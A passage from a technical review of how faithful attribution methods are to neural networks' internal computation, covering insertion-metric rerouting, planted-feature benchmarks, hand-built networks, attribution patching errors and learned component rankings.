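where $A$ is the intact insertion score and $A_{-S}$ the score without those channels. If a map's score falls from 0.50 to 0.20, then $\rho$ is 0.4. A value near 1 means that the partial images barely needed the features behind the original prediction.

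EQO's maps had a $\rho$ of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet-50. Every other method in the main comparison was between 0.357 and 0.458. When the researchers removed equally many randomly chosen channels from VGG16, the ratio was about 0.995 for all methods, so the drop doesn't come from damaging the network in general. Some of the VGG16 results are:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ |
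|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 |

(Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late layer by their gradients, and RISE averages the network's responses to many random masks.)

The ordinary ratios, such as 0.4, can be judged against the ratio for the complete photograph. That ratio is 0.5 or slightly less, because $S$ is selected so that removing it from the photograph leaves at most half the original probability. Partial images chosen by Grad-CAM or RISE therefore depend on these channels at least as much as the complete photograph does. The same is roughly true when the stopping point changes. In tests over three layers of VGG16, the other methods' ratios ranged from 0.21 to 0.35 when the researchers stopped at a quarter of the original probability and from 0.49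 to 0.66 when they stopped at three quarters. EQO's ratios stayed between 0.73 and 0.92 throughout.

Saturation could also produce a high $\rho$ without any rerouting, because the insertion score averages probabilities. Suppose the photograph gives its class a probability of 0.90, and zeroing $S$ lowers this to 0.45, a drop of 2.4 in log-odds. If an optimised image starts with log-odds of 6, the same drop lowers its probability only from 0.998 to 0.973, a ratio of 0.98. Both images lose the same amount of support from the original channels, but the optimised image keeps a high probability because its log-odds started higher. EQO maximises a logit, so it could easily produce images with such high log-odds. A version of $\rho$ computed from logits would help separate the two explanations, but Zhang and McMillan report only probabilities.

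Zhang and McMillan's comparison of activations gives some reason to think that more than surplus is involved. In the final block of VGG16, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations of the partial images and those of the photograph, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.344 for EQO and 0.640 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. A pure surplus would make the activations larger without changing their direction so much. But integrated gradients scored lower still, at 0.260, although their text describes EQO as the lowest. The partial images from integrated gradients also restore little of the prediction, with an insertion score of only 0.098. Low similarity alone therefore shows that the network is in a different state, but suggests that it has reached the same answer in another way only if the insertion score is also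 high.

### Explaining a black image

Another of their tests, which they took from earlier work on a method called FGVis, uses an all-black image, which contains nothing for the attribution method to explain. They used EQO to optimise the mask for each of the 999 ImageNet categories that the network did not already predict for this image. A trial counted as a failure if the network then ranked the target category first. The failure rate was 92.8% on AlexNet, 100% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, and between those values on three other convolutional networks. On DeiT-Small, an image transformer, it was 99.5%.

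In this test, the input was a black image and the reference was a different plain colour, so any picture had to come from the mask that blended them. EQO produced patterns that the network classified as the requested category, such as a dog, although neither colour contained any evidence for it. On a real photograph, some of the optimised score may likewise come from the outlines of the cut-outs rather than the pixels inside them.

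As the optimiser works backwards through the network, Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, sets to zero any part of the gradient that would push an activation further from its value on the original photograph. With this filter in both directions, the black-image rate fell to 0.1% or less on every network they tested, and $\rho$ on VGG16 fell to 0.360. The insertion score also fell, to 0.512, but was still above that of the best existing method, so a good insertion score evidently doesn't require rerouting.

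A weaker filter, which stops activations from falling below their original values but lets them rise, can pass the $\rho$ test and fail the black-image test. On VGG16 its $\rho$ was 0.424, in line with ordinary methods, but it produced the requested category from a black image in 95.2% of trials.

### How much this says about methods in use

These experiments show that a method can raise its insertion score by rerouting, but not that common methods do so. EQO without its filter is a diagnostic that nobody proposes to use for explanation, and none of the eight existing methods in the main comparison had an unusual $\rho$. One of those eight, Extremal Perturbation, also searches for a mask that preserves the prediction, but its $\rho$ was only 0.368 on VGG16. Searching against the output therefore doesn't cause the problem by itself, at least when the method also restricts the shape of the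 mask.

Zhang and McMillan overstate the case when they write that output-only metrics cannot detect rerouting. Their black-image test looks only at outputs, and so does deletion, on which EQO had the worst score in every setting apart from one tie. A researcher who ran insertion and deletion together would have had reason to suspect rerouting without examining the network's internals. Outputs alone would not have shown which internal features the optimised images had stopped using.

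The measure also has limits, which Zhang and McMillan acknowledge. Every partial image changes the hidden state to some degree, and no value of $\rho$ marks the point where an explanation becomes wrong, so the measure can rank methods but can't show that one is correct. It relies on setting channels to zero, which may put the network into an unnatural state. They did not try activation patching, but they did try setting channels to the mean, which produced some ratios above 1 that were hard to interpret.

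The method also carries over poorly to transformers. On DeiT-Small, the test masked image patches instead of channels, choosing those that most supported the original prediction, which makes it close to an ordinary input test. EQO had a ratio of 0.453, lower than the established methods AttnLRP (0.467) and SLOC (0.462), which would therefore be worse by this measure. The filter did lower EQO's ratio to 0.397, and the black-image test still clearly separated the filtered version from the unfiltered one. All the experiments used classifiers that assign one label to an image, so they provide no direct evidence about text.

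### Integrated gradients on sentence pairs

The closest thing to a test on text is an older experiment by Geiger and colleagues, who found that integrated gradients and interchange interventions agreed on which positions mattered in BERT. If the premise has "sleepy" where the hypothesis has "hungry", and the other words match, that mismatch often decides the label. The vectors above the two adjectives should then receive higher scores than those above a matching pair of words.

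They did, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test put the probability of so large a difference by chance below 0.00001. (One sentence in the appendix gives the higher scores to the matching positions. The caption of the accompanying figure gives them to the differing ones, which is also what the main text concludes, so the sentence is probably a slip.)

This agreement is fairly loose. Geiger and colleagues report no correlation between the scores and the success of the swaps at each position. They used first-layer scores because in later layers importance is concentrated at the special token at the start of the text, from which the classifier reads its answer. But BERT has combined the words only a little by the first layer, so a score there is close to a score for the word itself. The best swaps for the object noun phrases, however, were in the fourth layer.

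The agreement is also limited to which positions matter. High scores at "sleepy" and "hungry" don't show whether the vectors there encode two separate adjectives or the relation between them. Only the swaps provide evidence about that.

### Planting the answer in the data

Before researchers judged heat-maps by ablating channels, several groups tried to design tests in which they knew the right heat-map in advance. The obvious way is to add a label-predicting feature to the training data, train a network, and check whether attributions highlight that feature.

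This plan is flawed because a network trained on the data may not use the feature. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by training a network on two images, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both perfectly, so the researchers split each image in two to test the central and edge objects separately. With only the edge objects, the network was still right every time, but with only the central ones its accuracy was 50%, which is chance, so it had ignored the centre. Scoring heat-maps against the design of the data would have penalised one that correctly highlighted only the edge and rewarded one that wrongly included the centre.

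In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues had already found this problem in an earlier benchmark. Its designers had paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and assumed that an accurate network must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well with either the background alone or the animal alone.

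Their solution was to make the competing features less reliable predictors of the label. In a task with two classes, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then added an artefact, such as a watermark, according to the resulting label. A network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of $r$ and $1-r$, which is 70% when $r=0.7$. When $r=0.5$, the original image carries no information about the resulting label, so a network that scores 95% on enough new images must be using the artefact.

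Zhou and colleagues counted an attribution as correct if it fell on any area that any of the artefacts could have changed, because a network can also use the absence of an artefact. For example, if every positive image has a watermark at the top and every negative image has one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the empty strip at the top, so an attribution to that strip is correct.

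### What the planted features revealed

Researchers trained 100 networks to classify images from pairs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels fully at random and added one of five artefacts to the positive images: blur, a change of brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution in these networks should fall inside the altered area, because only the artefact predicts the label. None of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with about 40% for random scores.

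Methods generally did better on images with the watermark than on those where its absence was the clue. Only SHAP with watermarks improved consistently as the artefact became more visible. Even this pattern is awkward in practice, because people most need attribution methods for artefacts they can't see themselves.

However, the 69% is weaker evidence of failure than it appears. Accuracy shows which features decide the class, but an attribution explains a logit or a probability, which can vary without changing the class. If the watermark moves a network's score for the positive class by 5 in either direction and the bird's plumage moves it by up to 3, the watermark always decides the class and the network is always right. Yet when the plumage contributes its full 3, a correct attribution puts only 5/8 of the total, or 62.5%, on the watermark. Zhou and colleagues answer a similar objection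 by arguing that distraction by other features can account for at most the 5% of errors, but that counts only the cases where the distraction changes the answer. The effect may be small, because training on random labels gives a network no reason to depend on plumage, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

They ran similar tests on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so that the articles were the only useful clue. The classifier, which used attention, was more than 97% accurate. Some researchers had treated attention weights as an explanation of which words matter. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention, and the average across repeated training runs was still only about 10%. The argument about plumage is a weaker defence here, because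 the weights were barely better than random.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on it. A developer would plant a known artefact in the kind of data they work with, train a network that has to use the artefact, and check whether the method finds it. This tests the method on a network similar to the one the developer wants to explain, but not on that network itself.

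### Setting the weights by hand

*AttributionLab* criticises work on synthetic data, including that of Zhou and colleagues, for failing to guarantee that the network uses the intended features. Random labels guarantee that an accurate network uses something in the altered area, but not that it uses all of it. For example, a network might recognise a watermark by its first letter. Zhang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by setting the weights by hand instead of training the network.

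Their main network finds the most common foreground colour in an image. For each target colour it has a detector that checks the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Each check gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the detector computes

$$C=\max(0,\;I_R+I_G+I_B-2)$$

which is 1 if all three match and 0 if any of them doesn't. Later layers count the detections, and the count is the logit. An image with 30 red pixels and 20 blue ones gives logits of 30 for red and 20 for blue. Every red pixel counts equally towards red, every blue pixel counts against it once softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the background counts for nothing. The correct heat-map follows from the construction. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it is at least not a toy in size.

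The researchers compared attributions with this heat-map using the $F_1$ score and set the pass mark at 0.5. The score combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant pixels that the attribution covers. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often mixed up those that counted for a colour with those that counted against it. LIME's result depended on the algorithm that divided the image into patches.

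Integrated gradients passed with the background colour (20, 20, 20) as its baseline and failed with black (0, 0, 0), although the two colours are hard to tell apart by eye. This is unsurprising, because a background pixel scores exactly zero when the baseline has the same colour, but may not when the baseline is black. It is debatable whether this is an error of the method, since the scores are relative to a black image, which is probably not the comparison the user intended.

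Zhang and colleagues used the same networks to check the perturbation tests. In one version, the network ignores colours it was not built for. In the other, extra channels respond to any such colour and feed into the count through random weights, which imitates the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. For each perturbation test, the researchers computed the rank correlation between the test's ranking of the attribution methods and a ranking by agreement with the correct heat-map.

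| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to them erratically |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

(Sensitivity-N is a correlation test much like the fidelity metric.) These correlations cover only a few methods, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, insertion did worst in both columns, and with erratic responses its ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one. EQO later exploited this same test, and the hand-set networks suggest that it can mislead even when nobody is optimising against it.

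If a method fails on a network with hand-set weights, it isn't reliable on every network, but passing on a colour counter is little evidence that it works on a network that learned to recognise birds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their designs don't fully resemble trained models and include no transformers. The later work on $\rho$ examines ordinary trained networks, where no one knows the correct heat-map, and gets its reference by intervening on the network.

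### Token attributions and patching in language models

For language models, the natural test would be to score a prompt's tokens with an attribution method, patch activations at the same token positions, and compare the results. Such direct comparisons seem to be scarce as of October 2026, and the closest studies each include only one of the two measurements.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a model's internal information to score tokens. Its method, AT2, treats each head's attention weights as a separate feature and learns how useful they are for predicting the influence of earlier tokens. AT2 performs as well as methods that need many ablations, with much less computation. But it learns from the effects of ablating earlier tokens, so its success shows that attention weights can predict the results of input tests. It does not show whether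 the scores match the model's computation.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares gradient-based estimates with measured patching effects for attention heads and MLP units, but not for prompt tokens.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares attribution patching with activation patching on GPT-2 small's residual stream, layer by layer and position by position. Before the first layer, the vector at each position represents only the token and its place in the text, so attribution patching there is in effect a gradient-based token attribution, with the other prompt's word as the baseline. The paper tests whether layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, makes attribution patching inaccurate. A version of the model without normalisation gave very similar results, so the cause is probably something else. The comparison covers only one gradient method,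 which people seldom use to explain outputs to users.

One reason for the gap may be that it isn't obvious what a fair comparison would be. Consider again the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", which a model continues with "are", and suppose that patching in activations from "The key to the cabinet" gave these invented scores:

| Where the patch goes in | At "keys" | At "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 1.0 | 0.0 |
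| After a middle layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After a late layer | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An attribution that gives "keys" all the credit agrees with the top row and contradicts the bottom one, but only because the information has moved elsewhere by that later layer. The top row doesn't really test the model's internal computation either, because replacing the vector before the first layer amounts to replacing the word. Whether the attribution passes would depend on the layer the researcher chose.

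A counterpart of $\rho$ would avoid this difficulty. A researcher could find the attention heads and MLP layers that support the answer on the full prompt, delete the tokens that the attribution ranks lowest, and check whether the answer still depends on the same components. This test might also detect rerouting that happens without an optimiser, such as when a model falls back on a memorised fact after a researcher deletes the sentence that states it.

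## Attribution scores for internal parts compared with measured effects

Attribution scores for a network's internal parts are easier to check than scores for words, because a researcher can patch or ablate the same head or layer and compare the measured effect with the score. Researchers can also do this for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and a researcher can change how strongly it is active. Scores and measured effects often disagree, sometimes because the score estimates the effect poorly and sometimes because it measures something else.

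### The difference times the gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for each part. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, and testing every neuron takes tens of thousands. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects from one ordinary run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes gradients.

Let $a$ be a part's activation in the base run, $a'$ its activation in the source run, and $M$ the output measure, such as a logit difference, as a function of that activation. Patching measures the true change

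$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

For a small step, the output changes by roughly the slope times the length of the step, which gives the estimate

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla M(a)$$

A single backward pass on the base run gives the gradient $\nabla M(a)$ for every activation in the network, so scoring a thousand parts takes hardly more computation than scoring one.

The estimate is exact if the output follows a straight line between $a$ and $a'$. It can be wrong if the output is $\min(a,1)$, which rises with $a$ up to 1 and then stays flat. With a base of $a=3$ and a source of $a=0$, patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is −3 × 0 = 0, and a part that completely controls the output scores zero. With a base of 0 and a source of 3, the true change is 1 but the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3.

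Integrating the gradient along the path corrects this error. The slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the way from 3 to 0 and 1 for the last third, so it averages 1/3, and −3 × 1/3 = −1. This is the completeness property of integrated gradients, applied to a single part. Averaging takes several gradient evaluations for each part, whereas patching the part takes one run and is exact. Averaging therefore saves computation only if a researcher does it for many parts at once.

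### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2024, scores the connection from an earlier part $u$ to a later part $v$. It multiplies the difference in $u$'s output by the gradient with respect to $v$'s input:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u\to v} = (a'_u-a_u)\cdot\nabla_{\text{input of }v}M$$

This estimates what path patching would measure if it sent the new value to $v$ alone. In a made-up example, the source's activation adds 2 to a head's output along some direction, and only two later parts read from the head. Each unit along that direction raises the logit difference by 0.5 through the first reader and lowers it by 0.4 through the second, so the edge scores are 1.0 and −0.8. The head's own score is their sum, 0.2. A researcher who scored only heads might therefore discard this head, even though it has two substantial and opposed effects.

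The integrated-gradient version moves the whole input in steps from source to base and averages each edge's gradient over the steps. Ten steps take ten backward passes, however many edges there are. But all activations now change together, unlike when a researcher patches one of them, so the guarantee that held for a single part's own path no longer applies. For the same reason, integrated gradients gave each factor of the product $x_1x_2$ only half the effect of removing it alone.

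### Correcting for curvature

*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta=a'-a$,

$$\Delta = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives and describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. A second backward pass gives $H\delta$ without computing the whole matrix. If the output is $a^2$, the base 1 and the source 3, the true change is 8. The gradient estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, the correction is ½ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4, and together they are exact.

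The correction doesn't improve the estimate for $\min(a,1)$, because the slope and curvature are both zero at $a=3$. Splitting the path into steps does improve it. With five steps, only the last starts where the slope isn't zero, and the estimate is −0.6; with ten, it is −0.9. The paper's error bounds assume that the second derivatives change smoothly, which isn't true at the kink at 1. The usual components of a transformer are smooth, but a smooth curve that flattens out causes similar errors if the patch is large.

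Most of the error comes from what later layers do with the patched value. Some earlier corrections targeted the patched component's own activation function instead. The researchers found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

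They scored each method on the five parts with the largest measured effects, with the error as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Some of their results are:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, part by part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
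| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

In Pythia the patch was too large for one step, which overshot and doubled the error. Integrating along a part's own path should converge on the measured effect, but the last column shows an error of about 41% for factual recall in Gemma with ten steps. On the Pythia task, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about 40. Either the output is very irregular along these paths, or the estimate and the measurement correspond to slightly different interventions.

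By the paper's count, the one-step correction also takes more compute than exact patching, since it needs two backward passes per head and prompt, while patching that head takes one forward pass. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th, while a single patched run would have given its exact effect.

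The paper recommends correcting only doubtful estimates, which it flags using a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. But computing the score for a head requires computing its correction, so this approach saves compute only if there is another way to screen heads that takes less compute.

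*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures the effects of a few parts exactly by patching them, uses the results to learn how the attribution estimate tends to err, and adjusts the estimates for the other parts. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the test error. If the same few parts cause large errors on most prompts, measuring them exactly is probably the best use of limited compute.

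### One estimate, two robots

Attribution patching can work very well on one model and fail on another of the same kind. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested it on GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that produce robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", using a synonym, or deleting the text. They then estimated how much each layer affected the error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration, and patched some of the layers to check the estimates.

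The estimates and measured effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5. The worst cases in π0.5 came from reversed directions. At four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the effects measured by patching were clearly negative, down to about −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation as the cause, which is the $\min(a,1)$ problem in a real network. That can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the reversed directions raised the Pearson correlation only to 0.097 and the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251.

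The two models differ in more than how the instruction reaches the layers that generate movement, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. The researchers also used the estimates to choose which layers to patch, so the comparison may omit layers that the estimates missed under every kind of alteration. Anyone who relies on attribution patching therefore has reason to check it on the model they are using.

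### Matching the score to the intervention

An estimate can also disagree with a measurement because it predicts the effect of a different intervention. Suppose connection A carries a signal of 5 on the current input and 4.8 on average, while connection B carries 1 on the current input and 0 on average. Each unit of signal adds 1 to the output. Setting a connection to zero (zero ablation) lowers the output by 5 for A and 1 for B. Replacing it with its average (mean ablation) lowers the output by 0.2 for A and 1 for B, which reverses the order. A score that correctly predicts the effects of zero ablation would therefore look badly wrong in a test that uses mean ablation.

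Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested how much the accuracy of attribution scores depends on deriving them for the intervention being measured. The test used a model of the fruit fly's motion vision whose wiring follows the anatomy of a real fly brain. The model has only 604 adjustable types of connection, so Dhawan could measure the effect of intervening on every one. Across ten trained versions and two behaviours, edge attribution patching scores derived for zero ablation had rank correlations of about 0.9 with the effects of zero ablation. The same scores had a correlation of only 0.126 with the effects of replacing each connection's signal with its average on other stimuli. When Dhawan rederived the scores for that replacement, the correlation rose to 0.872.

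The mismatch had much less effect on which connections ranked highest. Dhawan also computed the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true top 20 outranks a randomly chosen connection outside it (0.5 is chance). It was 0.933 for the mismatched scores and 0.970 for the matched ones. Even the matched scores placed only about 13 of the true top 20 in their own top 20, compared with about 10 for the mismatched scores. Scores computed with the wrong baseline can still give researchers a rough shortlist of connections, but they shouldn't be reported as effect sizes.

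Integrated gradients did worse than the simple estimate here, with correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 for the two behaviours even with a matched baseline. This is probably because its path scaled all 604 connections together, while the test changed one at a time, as in the example of the product.

### Direct contribution and total effect

Some scores give a layer's direct contribution to the output, the direct effect that McGrath and colleagues measured, rather than an estimate of a patching effect. They leave out any effect the layer has through later layers.

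An early layer can have a large total effect on the output even if its direct contribution is zero. Suppose the first layer writes a value $x=1$ into the residual stream, and the last MLP reads it and adds $5x$ to the output. The first layer's direct contribution is 0 and the MLP's is 5. If a researcher patches the first layer with its value from a run where $x=0$, the output falls by 5.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared attribution scores with measured effects in two reward models. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives a single quality score, which developers use to train language models. Its last step multiplies the final residual vector by a fixed weight vector, so each layer's direct contribution is easy to compute. Nadaf ranked the 64 attention and MLP outputs across 32 layers by direct contribution, then patched each with its activation from the less preferred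 response.

For a pair of responses that tested helpfulness in the model Skywork, the three leading parts were:

| Rank | By direct contribution | By patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP in layer 31 (5.60) | MLP in layer 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP in layer 30 (1.90) | MLP in layer 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP in layer 29 (0.91) | Attention in layer 0 (6.09) |

The rank correlation between attribution scores and patching effects averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, over three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. It is well established that the late MLPs rank high by attribution, since the last MLP was among the top ten contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every model and dimension. The patching results, however, come from six experiments in total, and Nadaf says that the figures for each dimension are only point estimates.

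The toy example explains why the early layers rank high in the patching results, but not why patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for the change. That could be true of layer 29, but only the final normalisation comes after the MLP in layer 31, so no later layer can compensate for it.

A more likely reason is that the last MLP adds about the same amount for both responses. Direct contribution includes what the two runs have in common, which patching can't detect. This explanation works if 5.60 is the contribution to one response. If it is the difference between the two responses, the swap should have moved the reward by a comparable amount, and a near-zero effect would suggest something went wrong with the patch. The early effects also look too large to be transfers of quality. Preferred and less preferred responses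 differed by 6.4 on average on this dimension, yet patching the first MLP moved the reward by 30. Swapping that layer puts information about one text's words into a run on another text, so some of the effect is probably disruption.

### SAE features and a sentiment probe

Scores for SAE features also tracked measured effects poorly in one experiment, though its design probably explains part of the mismatch. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran GPT-2 small on sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. They used an SAE to split the residual stream after layer 7 into 32,768 features, then trained two probes to predict the label from the features at the last token. The linear probe was 76% accurate, and the probe with a hidden layer was 74% accurate. They kept the 116 features that the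 linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences.

SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (measured from an average baseline) then explained each probe's output. For the causal side, the researchers increased one feature at a time at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". They compared the sizes of scores and effects, which they call importance, and also the signed values, which they call direction. The rank correlations were as follows, with an asterisk where the result survived correction for multiple tests:

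| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG and gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Raw probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer | IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

For the probe with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far better than they agreed with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence of faithfulness. They are right, because methods with similar formulas can share their errors. For the linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical, so the four significant results the paper counts there are only two distinct results. When the researchers drew 20 features at a time with ten random seeds, no result remained significant after correction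 across the whole set of tests, so even the significant correlations are fragile.

The failure on direction has a simple explanation, at least for the linear probe. The score of feature $j$ on one sentence is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ its average over 100 training sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged this score over 2,000 other sentences from the same collection. Over so many similar sentences, $x_j-\mu_j$ averages close to zero, and whether it ends up slightly positive or slightly negative depends on which sentences happened to be in the two samples. The sign of the averaged score is therefore the sign of the weight times something close to a coin toss. The raw weight has no such factor, and it did track direction. (Exact Shapley values cancel in the same way for a nonlinear probe, because exchanging an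 example with its background example reverses the sign of every score.)

The table gives little evidence about whether SHAP gets the direction right for a single sentence. The researchers tested that separately by ablating features in 100 sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation between that sentence's SHAP scores and the signed effects averaged 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other. These correlations are weak, but better than those for the averaged scores, which were negative.

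Another part of the gap arises because Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately computed attributions for the probe but measured the effects of interventions on the language model. They wanted to test the explanation against the system that people care about, but a probe can rely on information that the model doesn't use, as the probe that read $x+y$ from a disconnected unit did. Ablating a feature changes the linear probe's output by exactly $w_jx_j$, so an attribution can describe the probe perfectly and still predict GPT-2's behaviour badly. A low correlation therefore combines the attribution's error with the probe's. Attribution patching would remove the probe's error by taking the gradient of the "wonderful" minus "awful" logit difference itself.

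Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a known cause of change, either deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence or appending a clause such as "it was wonderful." to a neutral one, with 100 pairs of each kind. They then measured how well the attributions ranked features whose activation had changed above features whose activation had not. SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520, close to chance, for deletions, although GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs.

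They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. They may be right, but the two edits also differed in position. The inserted word always came right before the final full stop, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. Appending a neutral clause to both versions of a deletion pair, or inserting the sentiment word in the middle, would separate the effect of position from that of the kind of edit.

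### Learning the scores from interventions

Even perfect scores for single parts wouldn't show which parts suffice together. Dhawan tried to reproduce the fly model's behaviour on at least six of eight test clips by keeping only the top-ranked connections and setting the rest to zero. This took a median of 320 of the 604 connections, even when they were ranked by their measured effects. Redundancy is one possible reason. Two redundant parts both score zero when ablated one at a time, but any small set that reproduces the behaviour has to contain one of them.

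Matryoshka attribution drops the formula and learns a ranking by intervening on many parts at once. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each part $i$ a score $s_i$ and replace its activation with a mixture of two values:

$$\alpha_i\times(\text{value computed in the current run})+(1-\alpha_i)\times(\text{value on the source input})$$

At each training step, the method draws a random budget $k$ and sets $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the $\alpha_i$ add up to $k$. With three parts that score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mixing weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The network then runs with these mixtures, and gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the output stays close to the base prediction.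 Because the budget varies, the same scores have to work for small sets and for the larger sets that contain them.

Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient the method computes is a form of gradient times input, taken at the mixed activations. They also prove that its expected scores after one plain gradient step are a form of integrated gradients. Anything it learns beyond these older formulas comes from further training. On the benchmark tasks, its rankings were similar to those from patching parts one at a time. The weaker gradient methods gave different results from it mainly for MLP blocks, not attention heads.

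Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the hidden test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts, patches all the others with source activations, and measures what share of the full model's logit difference remains. The score is the area under the curve of this share against the size of the kept set. If the kept parts behaved exactly like the full model at every size, the score would be about 1. A score of 5.6 means they produced logit differences several times larger than the full model's, presumably because the method removed parts that reduce the difference. Matryoshka attribution optimises nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures, as EQO does with the insertion curve.

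Arora and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a measure called compactness, which counts how often the right answer still scores highest and gives more weight to small sets. Their method and integrated gradients were much closer on compactness, and which one led depended on the kind of part. Drawing small budgets more often during training put their method ahead but lowered its benchmark score somewhat. Compactness is the more informative comparison for someone who wants to know which parts produce the model's actual behaviour.

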